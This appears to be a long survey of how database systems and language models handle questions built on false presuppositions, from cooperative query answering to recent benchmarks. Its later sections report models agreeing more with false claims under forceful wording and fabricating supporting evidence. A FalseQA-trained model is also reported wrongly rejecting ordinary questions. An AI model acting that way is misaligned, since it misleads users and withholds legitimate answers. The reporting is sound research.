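These parts of a query now have standard names. A minimal failing subquery is a part that returns nothing, although each smaller part of it returns something. A maximal succeeding subquery is a part that returns something but would return nothing if any missing condition were put back.

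Suppose someone asks a rental agency's database for a two-bedroom apartment that costs under $1,500, is near the station and allows dogs. The agency has three apartments.

| Apartment | Bedrooms | Rent | Near the station | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm Street | 2 | $1,400 | No | Yes |
| Mill Lane | 2 | $1,900 | Yes | (blank) |
| Oak Road | 1 | $1,200 | Yes | No |

No apartment meets all four conditions, although each condition has at least one match. Of the 14 smaller parts, ten return something and four return nothing. Two of those four are minimal:

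- near the station, dogs
- two bedrooms, under $1,500, near the station

The other two failing parts add a further condition to "near the station, dogs", so they tell the user nothing new. There are three maximal succeeding subqueries:

- two bedrooms, under $1,500, dogs (Elm Street)
- two bedrooms, near the station (Mill Lane)
- under $1,500, near the station (Oak Road)

The two lists are closely related, because to get a result the user has to give up at least one condition from every minimal failing subquery. The station is in both of these subqueries, so giving it up is enough. A user who insists on the station has to give up the dog and either the second bedroom or the rent limit.

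A system that reported only the first failure would therefore be correct but not very helpful. The user might leave the dog with a relative, search again for a cheap two-bedroom apartment near the station, and still find nothing.

### The cost of finding the failures

Parke Godfrey, at the University of Maryland, worked out how hard these searches are. Godfrey (1994), in *Minimization in Cooperative Response to Failing Database Queries*, which appeared in a journal in 1997, gives three results for a query with N conditions:

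- It takes N further queries to find one minimal failing subquery.
- For any fixed number K, the time needed to find K of them is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of N.
- Finding about as many of them as the query has conditions is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method for NP-hard problems that stays fast in every case as the problem grows.

The same results hold for maximal succeeding subqueries.

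Fokou, Jean and colleagues (2016), in *Handling Failing RDF Queries*, set out Godfrey's method for finding one failure. The program removes the conditions one at a time. If the query still fails without a condition, the program discards that condition for good. If the query now succeeds, the program puts the condition back and keeps it. In the apartment search, this takes four steps:

1. Without "two bedrooms", the query still fails, so the program discards that condition.
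2. Without "under $1,500", it still fails, so the program discards that too.
3. Without "near the station", only "dogs" is left. Elm Street matches, so the program keeps "near the station".
4. Without "dogs", only "near the station" is left. Two apartments match, so the program keeps "dogs".

The smallest failing part is "near the station, dogs". The method works because a query that succeeds can't contain a part that fails, so if removing a condition makes the query succeed, every failing part included that condition.

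The failure the program finds depends on the order in which it tries removing conditions. If it starts by removing "dogs", the query still fails, so it discards that condition and ends up with the other three. Unless the designer has put the conditions in a sensible order, a user who gets only one explanation is seeing one the program reached more or less by accident.

A similar method finds one maximal succeeding subquery. The program starts with no conditions and adds them one at a time, skipping any that would leave no results. Here it would add "two bedrooms" and "under $1,500", skip "near the station", add "dogs", and find Elm Street.

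Finding every minimal failing subquery is harder, partly because there can be so many. If a query has ten conditions, and any four of them have a match but no five do, then every group of five is a minimal failing subquery, and there are 252 such groups. Godfrey's program, ISHMAEL, was designed for this situation. It finds the first few failures quickly and then slows down predictably, so it can show users those while it looks for more.

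These results matter less for short queries, because a program can test all 14 parts of a four-condition query. Few people want to read 252 explanations anyway.

A method that Fokou and colleagues adapted from recommender systems can get the same information more quickly. It records which of the query's conditions each possible answer meets, using one search per condition. The program then keeps each answer unless another answer meets all the same conditions and at least one more. In the apartment table, the program keeps all three rows, which directly give the three maximal succeeding subqueries.

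### Explaining a failure with a rule

A minimal failing subquery shows which part of a query fails, but not why. From 1985 onwards, Annie Gal and Jack Minker, also at Maryland, used integrity constraints to explain the failure. This extended Mays's idea from the structure of a database to any rule its designers had written down.

In an example from Gaasterland and colleagues, a user asks which professors are enrolled in the course CMSC 420. The database has two relevant constraints: nobody is both a professor and a student, and anyone enrolled in a class is a student. Together they rule out any answer to the query. The system can reply with both constraints and the conclusion that no professor is enrolled in a class.

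Gal and Minker found the conflict using semantic query optimization, a technique Minker had helped to develop. It compares the query with the constraints before searching any data. If the query could succeed only in a state that the constraints forbid, the system does not need to search. This kind of explanation can therefore save time, whereas looking for a failing part always adds searches. The user also learns that the same query will keep failing as long as the constraints hold.

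Several sets of constraints can each explain the same failure, and some explanations are very long. Gal's system used rules of thumb to choose among them and let users limit how much explanation they received.

The method can also detect misunderstandings in queries that succeed, which CO-OP never checked. Suppose someone asks whether Susan is a student and is enrolled, and a database constraint requires all students to be enrolled. The second condition is redundant, so the system replies that Susan is a student and adds, "By the way, all students are enrolled." The user may not have known this rule, but people also add redundant conditions out of caution, so the redundancy only suggests a misunderstanding.

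Constraints can also shorten answers. If a user asks which professors teach classes, and a constraint requires all of them to teach, the system can answer "all of them" instead of printing hundreds of names. A plain list, like the list of ships with doctors, would mislead a user who didn't realize that it included everyone.

All of this depends on someone having written the constraints. Designers normally write them to keep bad data out, so they may not cover a user's mistake.

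### Offering a nearby query

A user who understands why a query failed still has to think of a better one. Kaplan's program sometimes helped by dropping a condition, for example by offering a list of everything NASA sponsored. Amihai Motro's SEAVE (1986), a mechanism for verifying the presuppositions behind a query, tested more general versions of failed queries.

Motro's method could broaden a condition as well as drop it. In Kao's example, a search for people who love beer finds nobody. If the database records that beer is a kind of alcoholic beverage, the program searches for people who love alcoholic beverages. If that fails too, it generalizes again, until it reaches a failed query whose more general versions all succeed. The user can then see whether the group lacks only beer lovers or has nobody who loves alcoholic beverages at all. Kao doubted that ordinary databases recorded enough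 of these category relationships.

Gaasterland, Godfrey and Minker developed a similar method, relaxation, which was meant mainly to find other answers the user might want. Gaasterland, Godfrey and colleagues, in *Cooperative Answers in Database Systems*, list three ways to relax a query:

- Replace a relationship with a broader one. A query about mailing someone an invitation becomes a query about communicating it, which includes telling them in person.
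- Replace a particular thing with a broader category, as Motro did with beer.
- Break a link between two conditions. A search for a hotel and a restaurant on the same street might become a search for a hotel on one street and a restaurant on any other.

The difficulty is knowing which relaxation the user would welcome. Someone who can't get a flight from Washington's Dulles airport to New York's JFK may be happy to take a train, but not if they are changing planes at JFK. The query is the same in both cases. Motro's later system FLEX and the Maryland group's system both dealt with this by letting users choose how to relax the query.

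The Maryland group also let users state lasting restrictions, called user constraints. A traveller who refuses to pass through JFK can say so once, and if they then ask how to get from Washington to Paris, the system leaves out a Pan Am route through JFK and offers a direct Air France flight from Dulles. Unlike an integrity constraint, a user constraint doesn't describe the world, so the database can contain flights that break it.

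A system that relaxes a query should tell the user when an answer doesn't meet the original conditions. If someone asks for a flight between 17:00 and 21:00 and the system offers one at 21:05, it should state that the flight is outside the requested range. Joshi and colleagues had made the same point about directions to Marsh Creek.

### Missing data

All of these methods can go wrong if the records are incomplete. The apartment table has no entry for whether Mill Lane allows dogs. A query for apartments that allow dogs skips Mill Lane, just as it skips Oak Road, where the landlord has said no. The system then reports that no apartment near the station allows dogs, which may be false.

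If Mill Lane does allow dogs, "near the station, dogs" is not a failing part. The explanation would then be that every apartment near the station that allows dogs costs at least $1,500. The user might have been willing to pay more, but has already given up on the area.

A program could catch this by rerunning the failing part and counting blanks as possible matches. It would find Mill Lane, and could reply that the database has no record of whether that apartment allows dogs. This wouldn't help with apartments that the agency hasn't listed.

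Kao argued that a system should distinguish "no" from "null". If someone asks who is taking CMPT107, "no" means nobody is taking it, and "null" means the system doesn't know who is. Kao collected cases where a database would give a null answer for different reasons. The table lists four of them, with a judgment of whether the user has made a mistake.

| Question | Why there is no answer | Is the user mistaken? |
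|---|---|---|
| Who is the dean of the computing science department? | Faculties have deans, but departments don't | Yes |
| Which textbook does CMPT898 use? | CMPT898 is a master's thesis, so it has no textbook | Yes |
| What grade did John get in MATH100? | This semester's grades are not in yet | Only about the timing |
| Who is teaching CMPT810 next semester? | It will be either Joe or Art, but the database can't record this | No |

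In the third case, the best reply is to tell the user when the grades will arrive. Kao describes a later program by Mays that could reason about how a database might change. If asked whether John had passed a course that was still running, it would reply that the semester hadn't ended and offer to tell the user when he passed.

An empty result shows that a user's assumption is false only if the database cannot be missing a matching record. Either a correct integrity constraint must rule out such a record, as with the professors enrolled in CMSC 420, or the database must be complete on the subject, as a university's list of its own courses probably is. According to Corella and Lewison, Motro's SEAVE stored completeness assertions alongside its constraints. Without either kind of information, a system can report only that it found nothing.

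Completeness usually varies within a database, so a single closed-world assumption for all of it is too crude. Fokou and colleagues report that in February 2015, 60% of the educational institutions in Freebase, a large collection of general facts, had no telephone number listed, and 95% had no faculty count. A query for colleges with more than 500 faculty would miss nearly all the colleges that qualify.

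Their main example shows that a minimal failing subquery doesn't distinguish a gap in the data from a user's mistake. A user asks for the ages of lecturers who teach a database course and are interested in the Semantic Web. The query has two minimal failing subqueries. One is the condition about age, which fails because the database doesn't contain people's ages. The other combines being a lecturer with having a research interest, and fails because only professors can have research interests in the database. The program reports both in the same form, although the user did nothing wrong in asking for ages.

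A query result can mislead even when it isn't empty. Mays gave the example of a naval database that has current positions for friendly ships but may have very old ones for enemy ships. A user who asks where a ship is presumes that the answer is up to date, and the system should warn the user if it isn't.

When a query fails because the database lacks data, it may be useful to know what to add. Comer and Tannen (2026), in *The Complexity of Finding Missing Answer Repairs*, study how hard it is to find the smallest change to a database that would make a missing answer appear. They show that this takes polynomial time for some classes of queries but is NP-hard for others, where even a good approximation is hard to find.

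### The Maryland system

By 1992, the Maryland group was combining most of these methods in a system called CARMIN. It worked with relational databases, which store data in tables, and deductive databases, which also contain rules for deriving new facts. The University of Maryland's *Cooperative Query Answering in Databases* describes CARMIN as both a system for other people to use and a test-bed for new techniques.

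When a query failed, CARMIN first looked for a constraint that made failure certain. If no single constraint did, it could combine constraints with the database's other rules and show the user how they led to the failure. If it found no such conflict, it looked for a minimal failing subquery by Janas's method, then relaxed that subquery to find the most general query that still failed. It also offered a menu of relaxed queries and left out answers the user had already seen.

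CARMIN used Mays's distinction to decide what to check first. It started with constraints because a query that violates one must fail whatever the data, while other failed queries fail only because of the current data.

The system accepted some questions in English and could reply in English. Gaasterland and colleagues give an example of why its replies needed careful explanation. A user who has said they won't fly United for more than an hour asks which flights from Washington to Chicago serve breakfast. The system leaves out all United flights. If it adds only that the user doesn't want long United flights, the remark seems unrelated to breakfast. The system must also explain that a flight serves breakfast if it leaves before 9:00 and arrives after 10:00, so every breakfast flight takes more than an hour.

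There is very little evidence of how well any of this worked. The 1992 survey describes what CARMIN could do but reports no timings or user trials. Corella and Lewison wrote in 2009 that they had not recorded the speed of the 1980s bibliographic system, and that other researchers had not published performance results either. Fokou and colleagues later tested speed on artificial university data containing 13 million to 130 million facts. They measured how quickly a program finds the failing parts of a query, but not whether seeing those parts helps people ask better questions or hold fewer false beliefs.

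### Why databases did not adopt it

In 1997 Godfrey observed that no commercial database gave cooperative responses. According to Corella and Lewison, Godfrey blamed the difficulty of the computation. They instead blamed a failure to turn the research into products. Corella's team had built its system in 1981 for a real bibliographic database, and speed had not been a problem. But the project ended before the database was finished, so nobody used the code.

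Godfrey's results make the computational explanation look weak. Finding many failures is the hard problem, but a product could have offered one explanation with only a few extra searches. The 1994 report had suggested a milder reason, that the methods were not obvious, which fits better with Godfrey having just found a simple one. But Corella and Lewison had no timings to support their side, and they were promoting their own search engine, which gave cooperative responses.

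The time needed to test a query's parts also depends on how fast the underlying system answers each query. Corella and Lewison's search engine sent its queries to Microsoft's Bing, which took between a tenth of a second and two seconds to answer each one. Testing 14 parts one after another could therefore take almost half a minute, so they ran the searches in parallel.

The richer methods also required someone to write constraints and concept hierarchies for each database. According to the 1992 survey, researchers had built most of the techniques in separate systems that represented knowledge in different ways, so a company couldn't easily have adopted them together.

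The simplest version did reach the public. By 2009, the website for the US government's register of clinical trials responded to failed searches by suggesting every smaller combination of the user's terms that would return results.

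## False presuppositions return as a research problem (2018–2023)

By the 2010s, much of the research on question answering had moved from databases to ordinary text. A typical system took a question and a passage, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, and picked out the words in the passage that answered the question. It had no way to correct a false assumption in the question. The right answer to such a question was not in the passage, but the system picked out some words anyway.

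Earlier collections of test questions included some that had no answer, but mostly by accident, according to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021). In *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang added them on purpose. They paid online workers to write 53,775 questions, each about a paragraph that contained a tempting wrong answer but no correct one. One paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty against hunting whales and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A careless system asked for the treaty's name will give the name of the Act.

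The correct response was to abstain. A leading system scored 86 out of 100 on the original SQuAD test but 66 on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored about 90. By January 2021 several systems had passed the human score.

### The "unanswerable" label

SQuAD 2.0 gave the same label, "unanswerable", to very different questions. The question about the treaty assumes nothing false, since the treaty exists and the paragraph doesn't name it. Another question asks after which battle Union forces left Jacksonville for good, but the paragraph says they went back and held the city for the rest of the war. The helpful reply is that they never left for good. But the scoring gave one point for abstaining and none for any other response, so a corrective reply would have scored zero, the same as naming a made-up battle.

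Google's Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries each paired with a Wikipedia page, used a similar label. Annotators marked a question unanswerable if no single paragraph on the page answered it, and about half of the questions received this label.

Kim and colleagues looked into why. Two of them examined 100 unanswerable questions built on words like "who", "what" and "when", and agreed that 30 presupposed something the page did not support. One question asked for the stock symbol of Mars candy, but Mars has no stock symbol because it is not publicly traded.

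Questions of this form made up about 69% of the collection, so Kim and colleagues estimated that unverifiable presuppositions explained about 21% of the unanswerable questions. That is roughly 10% of all the questions. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compare the 21% with figures for all questions, although it is a share of only the unanswerable ones.

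An unverifiable presupposition can still be true. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) studied 450 unanswerable questions from the same collection, but searched the web instead of relying on one page. They found a false premise in only 3%. One question asked which Harry Potter film came out in 2008, but none did, because the sixth film was delayed until 2009. Far more questions were too vague or badly formed (38%), or asked for a simple fact that the page didn't contain (25%).

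The samples differ somewhat, but most of the gap between 30% and 3% probably comes from how much material the researchers checked. A page can leave out something true, just as a database can be missing a record.

Asai and Choi also found that false premises are hard to spot from a question's wording. A program that saw only the question failed to recognize as unanswerable 8.5% of the badly formed questions, but six of the 14 with false premises. The sample is small, but the result fits database researchers' earlier finding that these questions are usually good English.

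### Which reply people preferred

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people wanted to hear about a failed presupposition. They chose 100 questions that clearly had one and prepared four replies to each. For a question about where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel, the replies were:

- The question is unanswerable.
- The question is unanswerable because the system could not verify that anyone sells these squirrels.
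- The question is unanswerable because the squirrel grows to 20 cm and has a membrane for gliding. (This reply was there to check that people didn't simply prefer longer answers.)
- A sentence about someone who had decided not to sell a gnome on eBay. (This came from a system that could search all of Wikipedia.)

Five raters at Google compared every pair of replies for every question, for a total of 3,000 comparisons. They preferred the reply about the failed presupposition to each of the others, especially to the bare "unanswerable".

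Work on CO-OP, ROMPER and CARMIN had lacked this kind of evidence. But the researchers had polished the explanations by hand and used only questions whose presuppositions had failed, so the raters never saw a system dispute something true. The study also measured which reply people liked but did not test whether it left them with fewer false beliefs.

### Generate, verify, explain

To produce such replies automatically, Kim and colleagues proposed three steps:

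1. Generate the presuppositions. A program parses the question and applies a template to each trigger. "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" becomes "some linguist invented the lightbulb".
2. Verify them. A second program looks for support on the Wikipedia page.
3. Explain the failure. If the program finds no support, it adds the presupposition to a fixed opening, "This question is unanswerable because we could not verify that".

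CO-OP had followed much the same steps, and Kim and colleagues apparently reinvented them. Their reference list includes Strawson and the linguist Stephen Levinson, but not Kaplan or any other work on database interfaces from the 1970s and 1980s.

They also made some of the same choices as CO-OP. They used "could not verify" instead of "false" because one page might not contain everything, and CO-OP said "I don't know of any" for the same reason. For questions that wrongly assume a single answer, they suggested that future systems list all the answers, as CO-OP did with the contacts at NASA Headquarters.

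Kim and colleagues do not, however, describe a rule for choosing which failed presupposition to report. The question about the year of the cat produces two presuppositions, that the Chinese zodiac has such a year and that it has only one. Both fail, but only the first is worth mentioning. CO-OP had a useful rule for such cases, which was to report the smallest part that failed.

The first step worked fairly well. From 53 questions the program generated 162 presuppositions, of which 134 (82.7%) were valid. Another 18 were ungrammatical, and the remaining ten were claims that the questions did not presuppose. For example, the template for possessives turned "Bachelor's degree" into the claim that a bachelor has a degree.

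Verification was much harder than in CO-OP, which had needed only an ordinary database query. With prose, a program has to determine whether the page's text implies the presupposition. Kim and colleagues mainly used models trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. They ran these on each sentence of the page and accepted a presupposition if at least one sentence supported it. This can't work when the evidence is spread across several sentences, as when a program has to confirm that there is only one of something.

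The best version judged 79% of the test cases correctly. A program that gave every presupposition the more common of the two labels would have got 78%. This comparison slightly understates the improvement, since such a program could never tell a supported presupposition from an unsupported one. On macro-F1, which counts both labels equally, the best version scored 0.60 and the single-label program 0.44.

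Even so, the verifier was too unreliable to help much. When Kim and colleagues gave a question-answering system the presuppositions and the verifier's judgments, the system's accuracy at recognizing unanswerable questions rose only from 69.5% to 70.3%. One of the successes was a question about who played David Brent's girlfriend in *The Office*. The original system named Julia Davis, who had voiced a woman Brent arranged to meet, while the new one labelled the question unanswerable. Many later methods have followed the same three steps, and Wang and colleagues found that fact-checking was still the weak step in 2026.

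### Questions from people who want an explanation

In *CREPE* (2022), Yu, Min and colleagues studied presuppositions that are false according to general knowledge, not just missing from one page. They collected 8,400 questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators read each question with its most popular reply and decided whether the reply had identified a false presupposition. If it had, they wrote down the presupposition and a correction. The reply saved the annotators a lot of research, and its popularity suggested that other readers had understood the question in the same way. Researchers were still using the collection in 2026, for example in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*.

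About 25% of the questions contained a false presupposition. Another team had found only 10% on the same forum because it didn't count presuppositions that the reply rejected only in part. Yu and colleagues put the share in Natural Questions at under 5%, and thought this was probably because Google had filtered the queries heavily. Another reason may be that people who ask why something happens are more likely to have misunderstood it than people who are looking up a date.

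Experts also ask questions with false presuppositions. Yu and colleagues found them in a quarter of 48 unanswerable questions that language researchers had asked about papers in their own field. One researcher, for example, asked how many annotators had worked on a dataset that a program had built automatically.

Yu and colleagues argued that a question with a false presupposition is answerable after all, because a system can reply by denying the presupposition. They cited Kaplan's "corrective indirect response" and required systems to write one as part of the test.

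They also reasoned as Kaplan had about what a question takes for granted. Someone who asks how martial artists can punch a cement block without breaking a hand doesn't say that the blocks are strong, but would have no reason to ask if they thought the blocks were weak. Kaplan would call many of these assumptions presumptions, but Yu and colleagues call them all presuppositions.

### Mistakes that are not about existence

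To see what people were getting wrong, Yu and colleagues sorted 50 of the false presuppositions by type. The examples here are shortened.

| What is false | Share | Example | False presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predicate (what something does, or what happens to it) | 30% | How is current stored in power plants? | Power plants store current |
| A property | 22% | How do martial artists punch cement blocks without breaking a hand? | The blocks are strong |
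| A causal or other link between facts | 22% | With today's technology, why can't we reproduce Roman concrete? | We lack the technology |
| A clause in the question | 14% | If water has to be 100 degrees to become steam, why don't saunas burn you? | Water has to be 100 degrees to become steam |
| Existence | 6% | What uses the 70 GB of a 1 TB disk that we can't use? | The disk has 70 GB of unusable space |

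Two of the remaining three cases were generalizations with exceptions, such as the belief that all insects live only a short time, and the third was an annotation error.

A method that tested only whether things exist would catch three of these 50 mistakes. CO-OP also tested the links between things. For example, if a database recorded what each power plant stores, a search for plants that store current would return nothing, and CO-OP could report that. But even if CO-OP caught every false predicate as well, it would miss 32 of the 50.

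The question about Roman concrete shows why. The concrete existed, modern technology exists, and we can't reproduce the original. The popular reply explained that the recipe was lost. The only error is in the assumed reason, which a search for an empty set can't detect. McCoy's program could explain mistakes about properties, and Stevens and colleagues had studied mistakes about causes, but both relied on knowledge someone had prepared about a particular subject.

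These percentages come from 50 questions on a forum for explanations, so they may not hold for other kinds of questions. An existence check would do much better on the search queries that Kim and colleagues examined, where nearly all the failed presuppositions came from triggers that mostly assume something exists.

### How people correct each other

The same 50 replies show how people correct a stranger's mistake. In 68% of them, the writer explicitly signaled that something was wrong. Most of the signals were negations, as in the reply about power plants, which began by saying that the current isn't stored at all. Others were words like "actually" or remarks like "You are mistaken".

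Yu and colleagues found that 80% of these signals came in the first sentence of the reply, before the explanation, so a little over half of all replies opened with one. The 32% of replies without a signal left the reader to work out the correction. The reply about the disk, for example, explained that manufacturers and computers count in different units, and then did the arithmetic.

### Why models did badly on these questions

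Yu and colleagues tested models on detecting false presuppositions, scoring them out of 100 with the same measure that Kim and colleagues had used. Random guessing scored 48. A model given only the question scored 66.9, presumably by picking up patterns in the wording. One also given relevant passages from Wikipedia scored 66.3, so the passages didn't help. Extra training examples raised that model's score to 67.1.

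Failure to find the right passage accounted for 86% of a sample of false presuppositions that the model missed. A likely cause, which Kim and colleagues had pointed out, is that writers rarely mention what is not the case. Someone writing an encyclopedia article on power plants has little reason to say that the plants don't store current. The closed-world assumption works for a university's list of its own courses but not for Wikipedia.

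People who could search the web but couldn't see the popular reply scored 70.9. About 43% of their errors were disagreements over what the question meant or assumed, or over whether the mistake was important enough to correct. When they could see the reply, people scored 85.1, while the best model scored 75.6. Some of the difficulty is therefore in the task itself, because a question's wording often doesn't show what the asker believes.

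Writing the correction was even harder for the models. On a scale from 0 to 3, raters gave their corrections an average of 0.6 when the models had to find their own evidence, compared with 2.7 for corrections written by people.

Yu and colleagues also tested a 2022 version of GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, on a single question. The question was how anything happens if every action has an equal and opposite reaction. It wrongly assumes that the two forces cancel out, when they actually act on different objects. None of the six responses identified this mistake, and most contained false physics. In one attempt the researchers added "Or did I miss anything?" to the question, and GPT-3 replied that they hadn't.

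### Training models to object

Some failures had a different cause. In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked five language models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. GPT-3 answered yes, but when asked whether tigers lay eggs, it correctly answered no. Three other models also got the first question wrong and the second right, while the fifth, MACAW, got both wrong. Hu and colleagues concluded that models often had the knowledge to reject a false premise but didn't use it.

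To test this, they built a dataset called FalseQA. Twenty people wrote 2,365 questions with obviously false premises, including one that asked for the names of some software developed by Edison. They then changed each question as little as possible to make its premise true, in this case by replacing Edison with Bill Gates. Because the two versions are worded so similarly, it is harder for a model to succeed by learning to recognize an odd style of question.

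Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned several models, or trained them further, on these examples. With just 256 pairs, the larger models could tell the two kinds of question apart more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With all 1,187 training pairs, the largest version of MACAW reached 87% and could usually explain what was wrong. A model can't learn facts about tigers from a few hundred questions on other subjects, so this is good evidence that much of the knowledge was already in the models before fine-tuning.

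It is weaker evidence about real users. Few people believe that tigers lay eggs, and the mistakes in CREPE often take specialist knowledge to spot. Training a model to object will not help if the model shares the user's misconception.

Training on FalseQA also made MACAW reject 12.6% of a sample of ordinary questions, none of which it had rejected before. Hu and colleagues reduced this to 1.4% by mixing ordinary questions into the training, which left accuracy on FalseQA almost unchanged.

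That 1.4% makes the model look better than it was, however, because the ordinary questions in the test came from the same collection as those in the training. The sound questions in FalseQA were harder because they differ from the false ones by only a few words, and judging from the published scores, the model still rejected about 12% of them. Its answers to ordinary questions also remained somewhat worse than before, scoring 49 out of 100 compared with 55.

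OpenAI released ChatGPT while Hu and colleagues were doing this work. They found that ChatGPT already handled such questions satisfactorily, but they couldn't investigate why because OpenAI had not published its training data.

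## How chat models respond to false presuppositions (2023–2026)

When CO-OP searched for linguistics courses and found none, the empty result triggered its check for false assumptions. A language model that answers without looking anything up gets no such signal, because it writes its reply word by word from patterns learned in training and can always produce a plausible next word. If a user asks when Marie Curie discovered uranium, the model can give a date as easily as it can for radium, which she did discover.

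*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* tested five small open models (ones that anyone can download) on 1,000 Reddit questions from CREPE, half of which had a false presupposition, and found that the models were about equally confident in their answers to both halves. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model's confidence scored only 0.49 to 0.58 at separating the two halves. Readings of the models' internal states scored 0.69 to 0.78, so the models had some information about which questions were faulty, even though their confidence hardly reflected it.

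Asking the models directly whether a question's premise was sound didn't help much either. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gave an average score of 0.93 to questions with sound premises and 0.84 to those with faulty ones.

Many commercial assistants now search the web before they answer, which partly restores the empty result a database returns when nothing matches a query. Jung and Gonen (2026) report in *PhantomBench* that searching often stops Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude from describing things that don't exist, probably because the search finds no matches. But a model may still get a rare term wrong when the search returns a few pages about it, and searches outside English may miss things that do exist. Privacy and safety rules may also forbid web searches in healthcare or national security.

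### Things that do not exist

To test models without a search engine, Jung and Gonen made up 62,411 names by recombining parts of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and another combination produced the "Dock Hill miners' strike". They kept only names that never appeared in a huge collection of web pages, books and papers. This applies the closed-world assumption to the web, so a few names may belong to real things the collection missed.

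They then asked models whether each thing existed, what its name meant, when it began and where it was found or took place. All but the first question presuppose that the thing exists. Six popular open models treated it as real in 16.2% of their replies to the first question and 33.4% of their replies about the meaning of its name.

The table gives the share of replies that treated a made-up technical term as real, for four of the 21 models in the study.

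| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where was it discovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, brief reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |

GPT-OSS 20B shows the problem most clearly. It nearly always avoided the mistake when asked whether a term existed, but usually accepted the false presupposition when asked where the same kind of thing was discovered. This repeats the tigers' eggs result on a much larger scale and with less obvious mistakes.

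The effect is not universal. Llama 3.1 8B made fewer errors on dates and places than on existence, but it tended to decline more questions about real things. When the made-up name was for an event, a place or a creative work, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as badly on the existence question (29%) as on the others (29% to 36%).

Larger models did not reliably do better. Among the Qwen 3 models, errors generally fell as size increased to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion.

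A reply that correctly declines to answer a question can still contain false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies, and 11 of them contained false or made-up information about something related. A user who has just seen the model decline to answer may be especially inclined to believe what follows.

### Stronger wording and longer reasoning

Most false presuppositions are about real things. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on roughly 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, some true, some false and a few mixed. It presented each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for a report confirming it.

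They also tested whether reasoning, or writing out intermediate steps before replying, helps. They ran six models with reasoning on and with it off or at its lowest setting. The models were GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-5 Mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and the 8B and 32B versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3. These models were available around December 2025, and all three companies have since released newer ones.

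One of the six, GPT-OSS 20B, also labelled each reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral. Its labels scored 0.93 out of 1 against the majority view of three people on 397 replies, so they are probably good enough for comparing large groups.

The table uses, as an example, the false claim that the Great Sphinx stands east of the Nile (it stands to the west). The percentages are the shares of all false claims that the models challenged, from the worst of the six models to the best.

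| Strength | What the user says | Reasoning off or minimal | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Asks whether the Sphinx is east of the Nile | 73–83% | 79–85% |
| Mild | Has heard that it is, and asks for more about this | 59–78% | 69–79% |
| Unequivocal | Says this is widely accepted, and asks for evidence | 48–75% | 63–76% |
| Writing request | Mentions credible sources, and asks for help with an article confirming it | 30–74% | 50–70% |
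| Writing demand | Orders a report confirming it | 16–57% | 30–63% |

Reasoning raised accuracy across all claims by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Even with reasoning on, the models left 26% to 42% of false claims unchallenged, counting neutral replies as failures. These averages include the neutral questions, which presuppose nothing. On the other four wordings alone, the models left 29% to 47% of false claims unchallenged.

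Missing knowledge explains part of this. With reasoning on, the models failed to challenge 15% to 21% of the false claims even when the question was neutral. But the claims were the same however strongly the user worded them, so the rest of the failures came from the wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning challenged 84% of the false claims in neutral questions and 59% in writing demands. Stronger wording also raised its support for true claims from 80% to 91%, so it agreed more often whether or not the user was right.

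Reasoning produced a modest gain, but its effects differed between models. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B challenged more false claims (67%, up from 55%) but supported fewer true ones (70%, down from 77%), so it had partly become more sceptical of claims in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved mainly on true claims, and when users asked for help with an article, it challenged fewer false claims with reasoning (68%) than without (74%).

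The two writing tasks measure more than presupposition, because someone who asks for a report confirming a claim may know it is false and be preparing for a debate. The unequivocal wording is a fairer test, and on it, the models with reasoning left 24% to 37% of false claims unchallenged. A language model wrote most of the queries, so real users might get different results.

Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, along with the reasoning behind each one, to find out what went wrong. In 57% of cases, the reasoning expressed doubt. In 82% of those cases, the model then made small factual errors while gathering support for the claim and built on them until it reached a confident false conclusion.

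They also report that 43% of the 240 cases involved selecting favourable evidence, leaving out contrary evidence or misrepresenting facts, which they call deceptive. "Deceptive" seems too strong for selection alone in the writing tasks, since the user had asked for a one-sided piece. It fits better in the roughly 12% of cases where the model made up evidence, nearly all of them in writing tasks, because a user can't properly discount a one-sided report if some of its evidence doesn't exist.

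### Knowing better without saying so

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, examined more directly whether models correct mistakes when they have the knowledge to do so. They used the positions that German parties had published for the 2024 European elections. One of their questions, translated from German, was whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a national currency. The CDU/CSU didn't want this, but the question presupposes that it did and is only about whether voters had found out.

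They asked three models 882 such questions, three times each, and people classified the replies. GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 38% of replies, accepted it in 41%, and was unclear in the rest. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which are much smaller, rejected it in only 21% and 10% of replies.

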